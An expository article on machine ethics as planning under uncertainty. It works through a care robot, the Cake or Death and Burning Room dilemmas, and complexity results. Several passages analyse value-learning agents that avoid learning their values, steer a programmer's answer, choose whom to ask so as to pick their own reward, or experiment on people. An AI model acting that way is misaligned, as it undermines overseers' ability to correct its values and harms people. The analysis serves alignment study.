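# The computational tractability of machine ethical reasoning by planning under uncertainty

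## How a planner chooses under uncertainty, and what "tractable" means

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence research on building machines that act in morally acceptable ways. Some researchers in the field describe a moral situation as a planning problem. They list what might be true, what the machine can do, how likely each result is and how good or bad it would be, and a program then works out what to do. This description can include facts the machine cannot observe and actions with uncertain effects, which are much of what makes real moral choices hard. But can a computer solve such a problem well enough, and soon enough, to act on the answer?

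A care robot works in the home of an elderly man who lives alone. One night, a sensor in his bedroom sounds an alarm. He may have fallen, or he may have knocked a lamp off the table. The robot can call an ambulance, go and look, or leave him undisturbed, and any of these could be a mistake.

### The model and its parts

The simplest model for step-by-step choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by four parts: a set of states, here "fallen" and "not fallen"; a set of actions, here "call", "look" and "leave alone"; a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after taking an action in a given state; and a reward function, which gives a number for how good or bad it is to take that action in that state. The next state depends only on the present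 state and the action, a condition called the Markov property.

In an MDP, the agent always knows which state it is in, even though the effects of its actions may be uncertain. The care robot can't see the state directly, so its problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A POMDP adds to the MDP a set of observations (alarm, silence) and an observation function, which gives the probability of each observation in each state. The robot keeps a belief, which is a probability for each state the world might be in, and revises it by Bayes' rule after every action and observation.

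Suppose the chance of a fall, before the sensor reports anything, is 0.1. The alarm sounds in 0.9 of falls and also in 0.2 of cases where nobody has fallen. A fall with an alarm then has probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and a false alarm has probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. Together they make 0.27, so the belief in a fall after an alarm is 0.09/0.27, or one third. The general rule has the same shape:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

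Here b is the old belief and b′ the new one, a is the action just taken, o the observation, T the transition function and O the observation function. The sum runs over all the states s the world might have been in before the action, and the denominator only makes the new probabilities add up to one.

After one alarm from a sensor that catches nine falls in ten, the robot still calculates that the man is probably fine. If the sensor had stayed silent, the belief in a fall would have dropped to about 0.014. A second alarm, if it is independent evidence, raises the belief to about 0.69. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that a correctly computed belief contains everything in the history that bears on the present state, so the robot can discard the individual alarms and keep only this number.

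After one alarm, the most likely state is "not fallen", but there is still a one in three chance that a man is on the floor. Acting only on the most likely state would be simpler, but the robot would leave him there in those cases.

### Paying for information

To choose, the robot needs rewards. Say that leaving a fallen man without help costs 100, calling an ambulance for a man who is fine costs 30, and going to look costs 12, for the delay and for walking into someone's bedroom at night. Looking settles the matter, and the robot then does the right thing at no further cost. The numbers are invented, and a good deal hangs on them. The expected value of an action is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability:

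| Action | After silence (belief 0.014) | After one alarm (0.33) | After two alarms (0.69) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave him alone | −1.4 | −33.3 | −69.2 |
| Call an ambulance | −29.6 | −20.0 | −9.2 |
| Look, then act | −12.0 | −12.0 | −12.0 |

After one alarm, the best choice is to look. Looking helps the man only by improving the decision that follows. Without looking, the robot could do no better than −20, so the information is worth 20, and getting it subtracts 12. If the bedroom were at the far end of a large building and looking subtracted 25, the robot should call at once.

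An agent that plans with a POMDP needs no separate rule for when to gather information. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that a POMDP draws no line between actions that change the world and actions that gather information, since most actions do some of both. In their example, a person faces two closed doors, one with a tiger behind it and one with a prize. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, opening the tiger's door gives −100, and listening gives −1 but identifies the tiger's side correctly only 85% of the time. At even odds, opening a door is worth −45 on average. After one growl from the left, the person can be 85% confident that the tiger is there, but opening the right-hand door still has an expected value of −6.5. The best long-run plan is to listen until the growls on one side outnumber those on the other by two, then open the door with fewer growls. If listening is only 65%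 reliable, the required lead rises to five.

### Policy, horizon and discounting

A rule of this kind is called a policy. A policy assigns an action to each state in an MDP, and to each belief in a POMDP or, equivalently, to each history of actions and observations. With the numbers above, the care robot's policy is to leave the man alone when its belief in a fall is below 0.12, look when it is between 0.12 and 0.6, and call when it is higher. Solving a POMDP means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward, and a program that does this is called a solver.

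The total depends on the planner's horizon, which is how many steps ahead it counts. With a horizon of one step, the care robot calls the ambulance without looking first. Looking would subtract 12 from the total and leave no step in which to use the answer, so a fallen man would stay on the floor, and the expected value would be about −45. With a horizon of two steps, the robot looks first, although nothing about the man or the alarm has changed. With a finite horizon, the policy may also need to choose different actions depending on how many steps remain.

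Often nobody knows in advance how many steps there will be. The usual remedy is to assume an infinite horizon and multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, a number below 1, once for every step of delay. The policy then maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, which stays finite as long as rewards are bounded. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, and a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. At γ = 0 the agent considers only the reward at the present step. One can also interpret the discount as a probability of 1 − γ that the process ends at each step.

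Discounting is mostly a convenience for an engineer, but in a moral problem it is also a judgement about how much future outcomes count, and it is easy to make that judgement without noticing. With γ at 0.9, a harm of 100 that falls on someone twenty steps from now enters the sum as about 12. That reduction needs to be justified unless the process really does have a one-in-ten chance of ending at every step.

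### Planning and reinforcement learning

So far the robot has had all its probabilities from the start, which makes its task a planning problem. Kaelbling and colleagues describe this problem as finding the best behaviour "given a complete and correct model of the world dynamics" and a reward structure. In reinforcement learning, the agent lacks at least part of this model and has to learn by acting and observing the results.

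The literature on machine ethics does not always distinguish planning from reinforcement learning. Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, explain that a reinforcement learner is not given the transition probabilities. But they then write out two small moral dilemmas as POMDPs, including the probabilities, and solve them, which is planning. Their agent asks a question to learn which of several specified possibilities is true, much as the care robot learns by looking. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, likewise discusses POMDPs under the heading of reinforcement learning. The confusion extends beyond machine ethics. Moerland and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, complain that the boundary has stayed vague, and draw it partly by whether an algorithm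 stores a solution for all states or only for some. By their definition, even value iteration, a textbook planning method, is a form of reinforcement learning.

The distinction between planning and reinforcement learning matters because an objection to one may not apply to the other. Stenseke worries that reinforcement learning proceeds by trial and error, which is intolerable where an error could be catastrophic. A care robot, for example, should not have to ignore people who have fallen to learn what happens to them. A planner makes its mistakes inside a model, where they hurt no one, but it needs that model first. A program may combine the two methods by learning the model and then planning with it. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), for instance, concerns ways to infer the transition, observation and reward functions from recorded experience,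 with a language model's knowledge as a starting point.

### What "tractable" means

The care robot's problem is small enough to solve by hand, but larger ones are not. Computer scientists describe this difference by how the number of computing steps grows with the size of the problem. They count steps rather than seconds so that the result does not depend on the machine.

Stenseke explains the idea with a salad bar. A diner who judges each of 30 ingredients separately makes 30 judgements. But sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple may each be delicious and still be revolting together, so a diner who insists on the best possible salad has to consider every combination. Checking all 1,073,741,823 combinations at one per second would take 34 years. Each extra ingredient doubles the number of combinations, so checking faster soon stops being enough. At a billion combinations per second, 50 ingredients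 take 13 days and 60 take about 37 years (Stenseke mistakenly gives 37 billion years).

Judging ingredients one by one takes polynomial time, which means the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. Trying every combination takes exponential time, because n is in the exponent, as in 2ⁿ. A problem is tractable, in the strict sense, if some method solves it in polynomial time.

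Planning problems can easily grow exponentially. Every yes-or-no fact the robot must track (whether the door is locked, whether he has taken his tablets, whether his daughter is at home) doubles the number of states, so thirty such facts give more than a billion. The number of plans grows even faster as the robot looks further ahead. With three actions and two possible observations, there are 27 different plans for two steps, 2,187 for three, and more than 14 million for four. Most of these are plainly bad, and a clever solver can discard them early, but in general hidden states make the problem much harder to solve than an MDP. Murphy calls computing the best POMDP policy "wildly intractable" even when the model is fully known.

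A claim that a planning problem is intractable concerns exact solutions, where the method must find the best policy and not merely a good one. It is also usually about the worst case, the hardest instances that fit the general description, and a particular instance may be much easier. The strict sense of "tractable" doesn't always match what is practical. A method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps on a problem of size n counts as tractable because it is polynomial, but it is too slow to use. An exponential method can be fast enough when n is only 5.

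An approximate method may return an answer that is worse than the best one. In the strict usage that Stenseke follows, the method must come with a proof of how much worse that answer can be. In robotics, "approximate" often covers any method that tends to find good policies, and "tractable" means fast enough in practice. Kurniawati (2021), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs) and Robotics*, argues that approximate solvers in this looser sense have made POMDPs practical for many realistic robot tasks, though solving them exactly remains infeasible.

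Under the looser standard, it is unclear how good an approximation must be to be morally acceptable. Stenseke asks whether a result with a moral value of 50 is acceptable when the best available result has a value of 100, but does not pursue the question because the answer would depend on the situation. A shortfall in expected value also does not show who bears the loss. A robot that is always slightly slow could have the same average loss as one that is usually prompt but occasionally leaves someone lying on the floor.

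### Three questions to keep apart

Before trusting such a robot, we would want to know whether its model can be solved quickly enough, whether the model is correct, and whether the model's best policy is morally right. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others.

The care robot's model can be solved by hand, but whether it is right depends on facts about the house. If the probability of an alarm when nobody has fallen is 0.02 instead of 0.2, one alarm raises the robot's belief in a fall to 0.83, and it should call without looking. The list of states may also be too short. The rise to 0.69 after a second alarm assumed that the two alarms were independent evidence. If a curtain moving in the draught set off the first alarm, it will set off the second too, and a robot with no state for the curtain will become more confident of a fall without good reason. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*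 (2026) describes a clearer case of this fault, a drone controller that cannot make good charging decisions because its state leaves out the battery level. More computing cannot fix the fault, because a solver finds the best policy only for the model it is given, so an exact solution to a wrong model may be worse than an approximate solution to a better one.

The easiest way to make a model solvable is to leave things out of it, but this can make the model less accurate. Stenseke notes this trade-off for models of cause and effect, where the restrictions that make the computation manageable may not fit reality.

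Even if every probability is correct and the solver is exact, the robot walks into the bedroom because someone set the penalty for doing so at 12 and the penalty for a needless ambulance at 30. The man might rank them the other way round. Or he might say that nobody may enter his room at night without his permission, which is a moral constraint, a condition the policy must satisfy whatever reward it would gain by breaking it. Averaging over outcomes is also a moral choice. Stenseke contrasts it with a more cautious rule, which picks the action whose worst possible result is least bad (this is unrelated to worst-case complexity). With the numbers in the table, that rule would send the robot to check on the man after every silent reading, because a silent sensor never quite rules out a fall.

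## Cake or Death and the Burning Room: two toy dilemmas solved in 2016

The people who set up the care robot decided in advance how bad each outcome would be, so the robot was uncertain only about the facts. Abel and colleagues wanted a planner that could also be uncertain about right and wrong. They assume a single "true" ethical utility function, which gives every outcome its correct moral value, and make it part of the hidden state of a POMDP. The agent then holds a belief about ethics just as the care robot holds a belief about a fall, and asking a person a moral question works like reading a sensor.

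They tried this on two small dilemmas. The first came from a paper about how agents that learn their values can go wrong.

### The agent that would rather not know

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, considers agents that learn new values while acting on the ones they have. Such an agent may foresee how a lesson will change its values. His example, Cake or Death, is named after a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. An agent thinks two utility functions are equally likely to be right, one that counts cakes baked and one that counts deaths caused. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. Before doing either, it can ask its programmer, without penalty, which is right.

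Armstrong's agent picks the action a that maximises

Σ P(w | e, a) × [ Σ u(w) P(C(u) | w) ]

The outer sum runs over possible worlds w, where a world is a whole history, including any answer the agent hears. P(w | e, a) is the probability of that world given the evidence e so far and the action a. The inner sum runs over the candidate utility functions u. It multiplies the value each one assigns to the world by P(C(u) | w), the probability that u is correct in that world. Abel and colleagues call this weighted mixture a meta-utility function.

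The rule fails if the programmer replaces P(C(u) | w) with the probability that u is correct given only what the agent knows now. The agent then expects to bake a cake if it hears "cake" and to kill three people if it hears "death", but it values these outcomes at 0.5 and 1.5, using its present uncertainty about which u is correct. Asking is therefore worth the average of the two, 1, while killing three people without asking is worth 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask. With the correct formula, a cake baked after the answer "cake" is worth 1 and three deaths after the answer "death" are worth 3, so asking is worth 2 and the agent asks.

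Even with the correct formula, an agent can avoid asking the programmer because it already knows the answer will be "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, it stays evenly split between cake and death, so three deaths are still worth 1.5. If cakes were easier to produce than deaths, it would instead try to get somebody to say "cake". The fault is that hearing an answer changes P(C(u) | w), and so the agent's values, but knowing what the answer would be does not.

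To block this, Armstrong proposes "conservation of expected ethics". Whatever the agent does, the average of the probabilities it might later assign to a utility function must equal the probability it assigns now. Beliefs about facts already behave this way in anyone who follows Bayes' rule. For example, a person who knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince her should be convinced today.

Armstrong then finds a case where the condition holds but the agent still avoids information. The agent knows it can make three of one thing and only one of the other, but will learn which is which only just before acting. It expects a value of 1.5, because it will make three of whichever is easy and has even odds of being right. Suppose it foresees a reliable source saying that the moral option is the hard one. After hearing that, it would make one of the right thing, worth 1, so it has a reason not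 to listen. The condition still holds because the agent's overall odds between cake and death stay even. Armstrong therefore requires the condition to hold given any fact, including which option is easy.

He stated this stronger requirement but wrote that it was unclear how to design an agent that met it. As a fallback, he proposed an agent that receives compensating utility whenever its values change, calculated so that it gains nothing by causing or preventing the change. Abel and colleagues object that such an agent has no motive to learn what is ethical.

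### Why a hidden moral fact removes the incentive

The POMDP differs from Armstrong's rule in two ways. First, its objective stays the same. It has one reward function, defined over states that include the moral fact, and only the agent's belief about which state it is in changes. Second, the moral fact influences what the agent observes, so an agent that can predict the answer to a moral question has already learned something about morality.

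Suppose again that the agent is sure its programmer will say "cake", and that the programmer is always right. In the POMDP, the probability of hearing "cake" then equals the probability that baking is right. The agent is therefore certain that baking is right, so it values killing at 0 whether or not it asks, rather than at the 1.5 that made not asking attractive.

The same approach handles the case of the hard and easy options. It uses four states, one for each combination of which option is moral and which is easy. If all four are equally likely and a truthful source can tell the agent whether the moral option is the hard one, then half the time the agent learns that it is and produces one unit of the moral option. The other half of the time it learns that the moral option is the easy one and produces three. The agent therefore expects 2 units on average if it listens and 1.5 if it does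 not. If it already knows that the moral option is the hard one, it expects 1 either way and gains nothing by refusing to listen.

A reader commenting on *Cake, or death!*, an earlier blog post on the problem, came close to this solution by suggesting that the difficulty goes away if a "world" includes what would happen under each strategy the agent might adopt, including what the programmer would answer if asked. A hidden state and an observation function together provide this information.

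All this assumes that the agent cannot change the moral fact. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, call a learning process "uninfluenceable" if it amounts to learning facts about the environment that the agent cannot control. In their example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker, which brings a reward of 10, or a doctor, which brings 1. If the parents agree, asking either of them only reveals which kind of world the child lives in. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", it chooses its own reward function by choosing whom to ask.

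Abel and colleagues' version of Cake or Death passes this test because asking leaves the state unchanged and no action turns "baking is right" into "killing is right". But a POMDP can fail it if it includes an action that persuades the programmer, changing the state from "baking is right" to "killing is right". The best plan is then to use that action and kill, for a guaranteed reward of 3. Such a transition is mathematically allowed. If the hidden "ethical" fact is really a person's preference, leaving the transition out may be unrealistic, since people can be persuaded.

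### Cake or Death in full

The POMDP has three states: one in which baking is right, one in which killing is right, and an end state that the agent enters after baking or killing. The agent can bake a cake, kill three people, or ask a companion which is right, and the companion always answers correctly. Baking when baking is right gives a reward of 1, killing when killing is right gives 3, and everything else, including asking, gives 0. At the start, the agent believes baking and killing are equally likely to be right.

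| Policy | If baking is right | If killing is right | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bake at once | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Kill at once | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Ask, then do what the answer recommends | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Asking is best, and the information is worth 0.5. This calculation leaves out the discount factor that the general definition of a POMDP includes. Asking first delays baking or killing by one step, so with discounting it is worth 2γ, and an agent with γ below 0.75 would kill without asking.

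It is generous to assume that the companion is always right. Suppose instead that the agent may ask one question, and that the answer is right with probability q, where q is between 0.5 and 1. Following the answer is then worth 0.5 × q × 1 + 0.5 × q × 3, or 2q. If q is 0.9, that is 1.8, which is better than the 1.5 from killing at once. If q is 0.75, both are worth 1.5, so asking doesn't help. After hearing "cake", the agent still gives probability 1 − q to killing being right, so killing is worth 3(1 − q) and baking is worth q. Baking is therefore better only if q is above 0.75. Below that, the agent kills regardless of the answer.

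A second question can make asking worthwhile. If each answer is right 70% of the time and the answers are independent, killing still has the higher expected value after one "cake" answer. After two, the probability that killing is right falls to about 0.16, and the agent bakes. A plan that asks twice and bakes only if both answers are "cake" is worth 1.61, compared with 1.5 for killing without asking. A solver whose horizon is too short to include the second question would not find this plan.

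These odd results come from the rewards. The highest reward for killing when killing is right is three times the highest reward for baking when baking is right, so an agent that cannot ask will kill whenever it thinks there is more than a 25% chance that killing is right. Such an agent would kill three people even if it were 70% sure that baking was right. Abel and colleagues state that there are no penalties for choosing the wrong action, so wrongly killing three people scores 0, the same as wrongly baking a cake.

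Changing one number reverses the agent's behaviour. If a wrongful killing is worth −100, killing at once is worth −48.5, while baking at once is still worth 0.5 and asking a perfectly reliable companion is still worth 2. With an unreliable companion, the agent now bakes regardless of the answer unless the companion is right more than about 97% of the time. This agent is morally far more acceptable than the first, and the improvement comes entirely from the changed value rather than from the solver.

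*Cake or death toy model for corrigibility*, a blog post from 2016, adds a choice of whom to ask. A hundred people named Harry will say "Cake!" and one named Gertrude will say "Death!". In a POMDP, what the agent learns from them depends on the observation function, which the designer must specify before planning starts. If the designer assumes that each person would give the same answer whatever was right, no answer changes the belief, and with the original rewards the agent kills. If the designer treats them as independent witnesses who are each right 70% of the time, the Harrys' answers shift the belief decisively towards cake.

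Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, criticise the example on philosophical grounds. They credit the approach with a separate moral reward function, without which there would be no basis for calling any of the agent's behaviour moral or immoral. But they call the moral theory in the example very odd, because in one of its states killing three people is the morally best thing to do. The policy that Abel and colleagues describe as sensible ends in three deaths half the time, by the agent's own estimate. Knoks and Slavkovik also argue that the agent's policy is only incidentally moral, since the agent selects it for maximising expected reward. This complaint is weaker, because the only reward in the model is the moral one, so maximising expected reward is the same as doing what is morally best on average. Rejecting averaging as a response to moral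 uncertainty is a different objection, and it applies to nearly every planner in this field.

### The Burning Room

The 2016 paper introduces the second dilemma, the Burning Room. An object is in a room that may be on fire, and a person who doesn't want to go in tells a robot to fetch it. The robot doesn't know whether the person would rather lose the object or the robot. The person might risk the robot for a beloved pet but not for a can of soda. The short route leads through the fire, which destroys the robot with probability 0.7. The long route avoids the fire but takes longer, and the object burns with probability 0.05. The robot can also ask the person first.

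Five yes-or-no facts make up the state: whether there is a fire, whether the robot is destroyed, whether the object is destroyed, whether the person values the robot more than the object, and whether the object has reached the person safely. That gives 32 combinations. The rewards are these:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Object safe, by the short route | 10 |
| Object safe, by the long route | 6 |
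| Object destroyed | −10 |
| Robot destroyed, and the person values the object more | −5 |
| Robot destroyed, and the person values the robot more | −20 |
| Asking | −0.5 |

Without a fire there is nothing to discuss. The short route is worth 10 and the long route 6. With a fire, the paper prints the following values:

| Policy | Person values the robot more | Person values the object more |
|---|---|---|
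| Long route | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Short route | −11 | 6.5 |
| Ask, then take the long route for "robot" or the short route for "object" | −0.5 + 5.7γ | −0.5 + 6.5γ |

Abel and colleagues conclude that if there is a fire, the robot should ask first and then act on the answer.

Comparing the policies requires the probability that the person values the object more. The paper gives an even split for Cake or Death but states no starting belief for the Burning Room and no value for the discount factor γ. With even odds and no discounting, which is the most favourable case for asking, the policy that asks is worth 5.6 and the long route without asking is worth 5.7. On the printed values, the robot should therefore take the long route without asking.

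If the answer is "robot", the robot takes the long route, as it would have done without asking. If the answer is "object", the result improves from 5.7 to 6.5, a gain of 0.8. Since the two answers are equally likely, the expected gain from asking is 0.4, which is less than the 0.5 penalty for asking.

With the printed values, asking is the best choice if there is almost no discounting and the robot starts out believing there is between about a 63% and 97% chance that the person values the object more. If γ is below about 0.96, no starting belief makes asking the best choice.

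The printed values are also inconsistent about how the rewards work. The −11 is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−20), so a robot that burns incurs the penalty for its loss and earns no reward for the object. The 6.5 is 10 + 0.7 × (−5), so the object always arrives, even when the robot burns on the way. Yet the robot takes the same route through the same fire in both cases, and only the person's preference differs. The 5.7 for the long route is 0.95 × 6, which leaves out the −10 for the 5% chance that the object burns. Including it gives 5.2.

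The reward function can be read consistently in either way. These are the results with a fire and no discounting, with the −10 included:

| | One reward per outcome | Rewards added up |
|---|---|---|
| Long route | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Short route, robot valued more | −11 | −4 |
| Short route, object valued more | −0.5 | 6.5 |
| Ask, then take the better route (even odds) | 4.7 | 5.35 |

If each outcome brings a single reward, the long route is better whatever the person prefers. The robot would take it regardless of the answer, so asking only lowers the total reward by 0.5. If the rewards add up, and the object reaches the person even when the robot burns, asking has an expected reward of 5.35, compared with 5.2 for not asking. A discount factor of 0.97 is enough to make not asking better.

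The paper's conclusion can therefore be defended on one of two readings, and only narrowly. The mistake doesn't undermine the general proposal, since different rewards would make asking clearly best. But it does suggest some caution about larger models, because the recommended policy doesn't follow from the numbers given with it even in a model with two routes and one question, which a reader can check by hand.

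More strangely, the penalty for losing the object is 10 whether it is a can of soda or a pet. The person's preference affects only the penalty for losing the robot. So when the robot learns that it has been sent for a beloved pet, its own destruction becomes less bad in the model, but the pet's death becomes no worse. A more natural version would vary the penalty for losing the object instead, which would again change the value of asking.

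The model also seems to assume that the robot knows from the start whether there is a fire. The recommended policy depends on whether there is one, but none of the three possible observations (the two answers and a blank) indicates a fire. In the story, the room is only "potentially" on fire. A robot that had to find out would face two hidden facts, one about the room and one about the person. A POMDP handles this combination well, but the worked example does not include it.

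Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, counts both dilemmas among the few that researchers use to test machine ethics programs, because there are no agreed benchmarks. He describes the Burning Room as a case in which an agent cannot decide because it lacks information and the time to get it. A planner can still decide when the robot cannot ask, by averaging over the two possible preferences. At even odds, it takes the long route.

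### Would it experiment on people to find out?

The agent doesn't ask a question if the penalty for asking is large enough. Abel and colleagues draw the reassuring conclusion that such an agent would not perform horrible medical experiments on people to find out whether those experiments are highly unethical.

Cake or Death itself shows how much this assumes. Suppose the friendly companion is replaced by an experiment that injures someone but always reveals whether baking or killing is right. The original reward function gives 0 to every action it doesn't list, so the experiment carries no penalty, and the agent chooses the plan that begins with it, which is worth 2. To prevent this, the designer must give the experiment a penalty of more than 0.5, and so must already have decided that injuring people is bad.

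Perhaps we could leave the agent to work that out from its own uncertainty. Suppose it doesn't know whether experiments on people are wrong, and the first one will settle the question. If they are permissible, the research that follows has a value of 30. If they are wrong, the first experiment has a value of −100 and the agent stops there. If the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that they are wrong, it expects −50 + 15 = −35 and doesn't experiment. At 20%, it expects −20 + 24 = 4 and goes ahead. It runs the first experiment only if the probability is below about 23%.

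According to the paper, the agent selects only exploratory actions that are "not potentially very costly". This claim is too strong, because the agent compares average losses with average gains, and a large enough gain will outweigh a small chance of something terrible. The claim holds if the model already gives the terrible action a large enough penalty in enough of the states the agent considers likely. Otherwise, the guarantee would require a moral constraint that forbids the experiment whatever it might reveal, and neither dilemma contains one.

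### What the authors left for later

The two examples do show that a POMDP can represent uncertainty about what is right alongside uncertainty about facts, and can calculate the value of asking a moral question in the same way as the value of any other action. Armstrong had identified the problem of agents that avoid learning their values. In this standard model, the problem does not arise as long as the values stay fixed and the answers are modelled correctly. The paper also offered code for both dilemmas so that others could extend them. These are gains over a program that needs every moral rule in advance.

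Someone still has to list the candidate utility functions, although Abel and colleagues say that the approach removes the requirement to give the agent specific ethical norms beforehand. The agent cannot come to believe in a utility function that is missing from the list. Cake or Death lists only two. If killing were wrong and baking were also wrong, because the flour belonged to somebody else, the agent could not discover this by asking questions. On the related question of the answers, Nallur says that a designer who wants ethical behaviour has to make sure it can be derived from what the agent can observe.

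"Reinforcement Learning as a Framework for Ethical Decision Making" calls modelling the space of possible utility functions, and the way observations depend on them, a critical part of putting the idea into practice. It suggests that work on learning from people may help, including inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people value from how they behave, and methods that use people's feedback or ordinary language. The "ask" action stands in for all of these methods. Later planners that treat a person's goal as hidden have no such convenient question to ask.

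The paper lists several open problems. A lesson about what is ethical in one setting may mislead the agent in another, and two teachers may disagree. The paper suggests either that one person should teach the agent and take responsibility for what it does, or that the agent should learn everyone's preferences and maximise some combination of them, but it doesn't choose between the two. Other people may have aims that conflict with the agent's, which would require the agent to reason about their strategies too. The agent should also be able to explain its plans, but according to the paper, no known program could put a planner's predictions and values into compact, understandable words. The paper also suggests using reinforcement learning to state more precisely what people mean by a "singularity", a runaway growth in machine intelligence.

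Some of the difficulty is in the choice of examples. In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) reviewed several dozen papers and found that different teams rarely used the same test problems, which made their methods hard to compare. They list only two papers under POMDPs. They also warn against "anecdotal ethics", methods built around the moral sensitivities of their developers, and remark that some examples in the field seem to be more about learning preferences than about ethics. The Burning Room is arguably one of these, since a robot deciding whether to fetch a can of soda is learning what its owner wants, which people would not ordinarily call a moral discovery.

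Computation is the first item on the paper's list. The paper cites proofs that solving a POMDP exactly is intractable with a finite horizon and impossible in general with an infinite one. It calls for approximate solvers with a guaranteed limit on their error, so that the agent never strays too far from the best ethical behaviour. The two dilemmas, with three states in one and 32 in the other, are too small to test tractability. The paper works out the values of a few policies in each by hand and gives no running times.

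## What complexity proofs say about moral planning

Each proof that Abel and colleagues cited covers a particular kind of model, so its relevance to a moral machine depends on which kind the machine uses. In a 2023 survey, published in a journal in 2024, Stenseke brings together the main theorems and applies them to moral theories.

### When the agent can see the state

The easiest case is an MDP with a finite horizon and a written list of its states, which the planner can solve by working backwards. With one step left, it compares the immediate rewards of the actions in each state. With two steps left, it adds to each reward the average value of the possible next states, which it has already calculated. Each step takes one small calculation for every combination of state, action and next state, so the total is the number of steps times the number of actions times the square of the number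 of states. This total is polynomial, so the problem is tractable.

Stenseke writes that finite MDPs and POMDPs are generally not tractable, which is too strong for finite MDPs. The results he cites from Mundhenk and colleagues (2000) cover many versions of the problem, from ones solvable in polynomial time to ones that need exponential memory. The difficulty depends largely on how the designer represents the model, what the agent can observe and which policies it may use.

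Even for MDPs, planning time grows exponentially with the number of yes-or-no facts, because the time is polynomial in the number of states and each fact doubles that number. With ten facts and three actions, the care robot has 1,024 states and needs about three million calculations for each step of its horizon, which take about three milliseconds at a billion per second. With thirty facts, it needs about 3.5 × 10¹⁸ calculations per step, which take 110 years. A solver can skip the many moves between states that never happen. But even if every action had only one possible result, sixty facts, which a designer can write on two sheets of paper, would bring the time back to 110 years.

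### When the state is hidden

If the care robot's bedroom sensor can also report a fault, there are three possible observations as well as three actions. A three-step policy specifies one action for the start, one for each of the three possible first observations, and one for each of the nine possible pairs of observations. That is 13 choices with three options each, which gives 3¹³, or about 1.6 million, possible policies. A four-step policy has 40 choices, which gives 3⁴⁰, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹, possible policies.

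A solver can start from the last step and pick the best action for each history separately, instead of trying these policies one at a time. This works because what the robot should do after an alarm doesn't depend on what it would have done after silence. Four steps require evaluating only 2,460 actions, so the number of policies makes short problems look much harder than they are. But each further step multiplies the work by about nine, so ten steps take 1.3 billion evaluations and twenty take about 4.6 × 10¹⁸.

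According to Stenseke, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finite-horizon POMDPs are PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. "Complete" means that the problem belongs to this class and is as hard as anything in it, so a fast method for POMDPs would give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE. Almost all computer scientists believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

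This theorem concerns horizons that can grow with the problem. If the robot never looks more than four steps ahead, the backward method takes polynomial time in the numbers of states, actions and observations, so the length of the plan no longer causes exponential growth. The polynomial has a high degree, however, and each added fact still multiplies the number of states.

The result is stronger for infinite horizons. Stenseke cites a proof by Madani, Hanks and Condon that finding optimal solutions is undecidable, so no algorithm can do it for every such POMDP, even with unlimited time. The proof is about the exact optimum. If γ is 0.9 and rewards lie between −100 and 100, everything after the first 66 steps changes the discounted total by less than 1. A planner that looks 66 steps ahead can therefore come close to the best policy, though it still has to solve a finite-horizon POMDP.

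Adding a second agent makes planning harder. Suppose another robot waits in the hall with its own sensor, and the two cannot communicate. Over four steps, they have about 1.5 × 10³⁸ pairs of policies to choose from. Working backwards one history at a time no longer works, because the best response to an alarm in the bedroom depends on what the hall robot will do, which depends on readings the bedroom robot never receives. According to Stenseke, Bernstein and colleagues (2002) proved that such problems are NEXP-hard, meaning they are at least as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Mathematicians have proved, without relying on any unproven assumption, that problems this hard have no polynomial-time method.

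Those two robots share a goal, but when other agents have goals of their own, the planner may have to model how they plan, including how they model the planner. Stenseke describes an extension of the POMDP that does this to a fixed number of levels. With four possible models of the other agent at each of four levels, the planner has to solve 256 ordinary POMDPs to make one decision.

### Computing consequences

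Stenseke uses these theorems to ask what it would take to follow a moral theory exactly. He begins with consequentialism, the family of theories that judge an act by its outcomes, and finds it hard to compute even when no facts are hidden.

He imagines an oracle that gives the moral value of any plan in one step, to separate the difficulty of comparing outcomes from that of predicting them. An agent that may perform one of ten actions queries the oracle ten times. If it may combine actions, using each at most once, there are 1,023 combinations. If the order also matters, as it does when a robot can lift a man before or after checking his neck, there are 9,864,100 plans. As at the salad bar, the agent has to check them all, because the value of a combination may be unrelated to the values of its parts.

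The argument depends mostly on that last assumption. If the values of different plans were unrelated, somebody would have to specify each one separately. A moral theory for thirty actions would need about a billion entries, even ignoring the order of the actions, and reading them all would take the agent a long time. Utilitarianism, which requires an agent to produce the most well-being overall, can be stated in one sentence, and the values it assigns have a great deal of structure that a solver might use. But structure doesn't guarantee an easy problem. Stenseke notes that many planning tasks are PSPACE-complete even when short rules describe what every action does.

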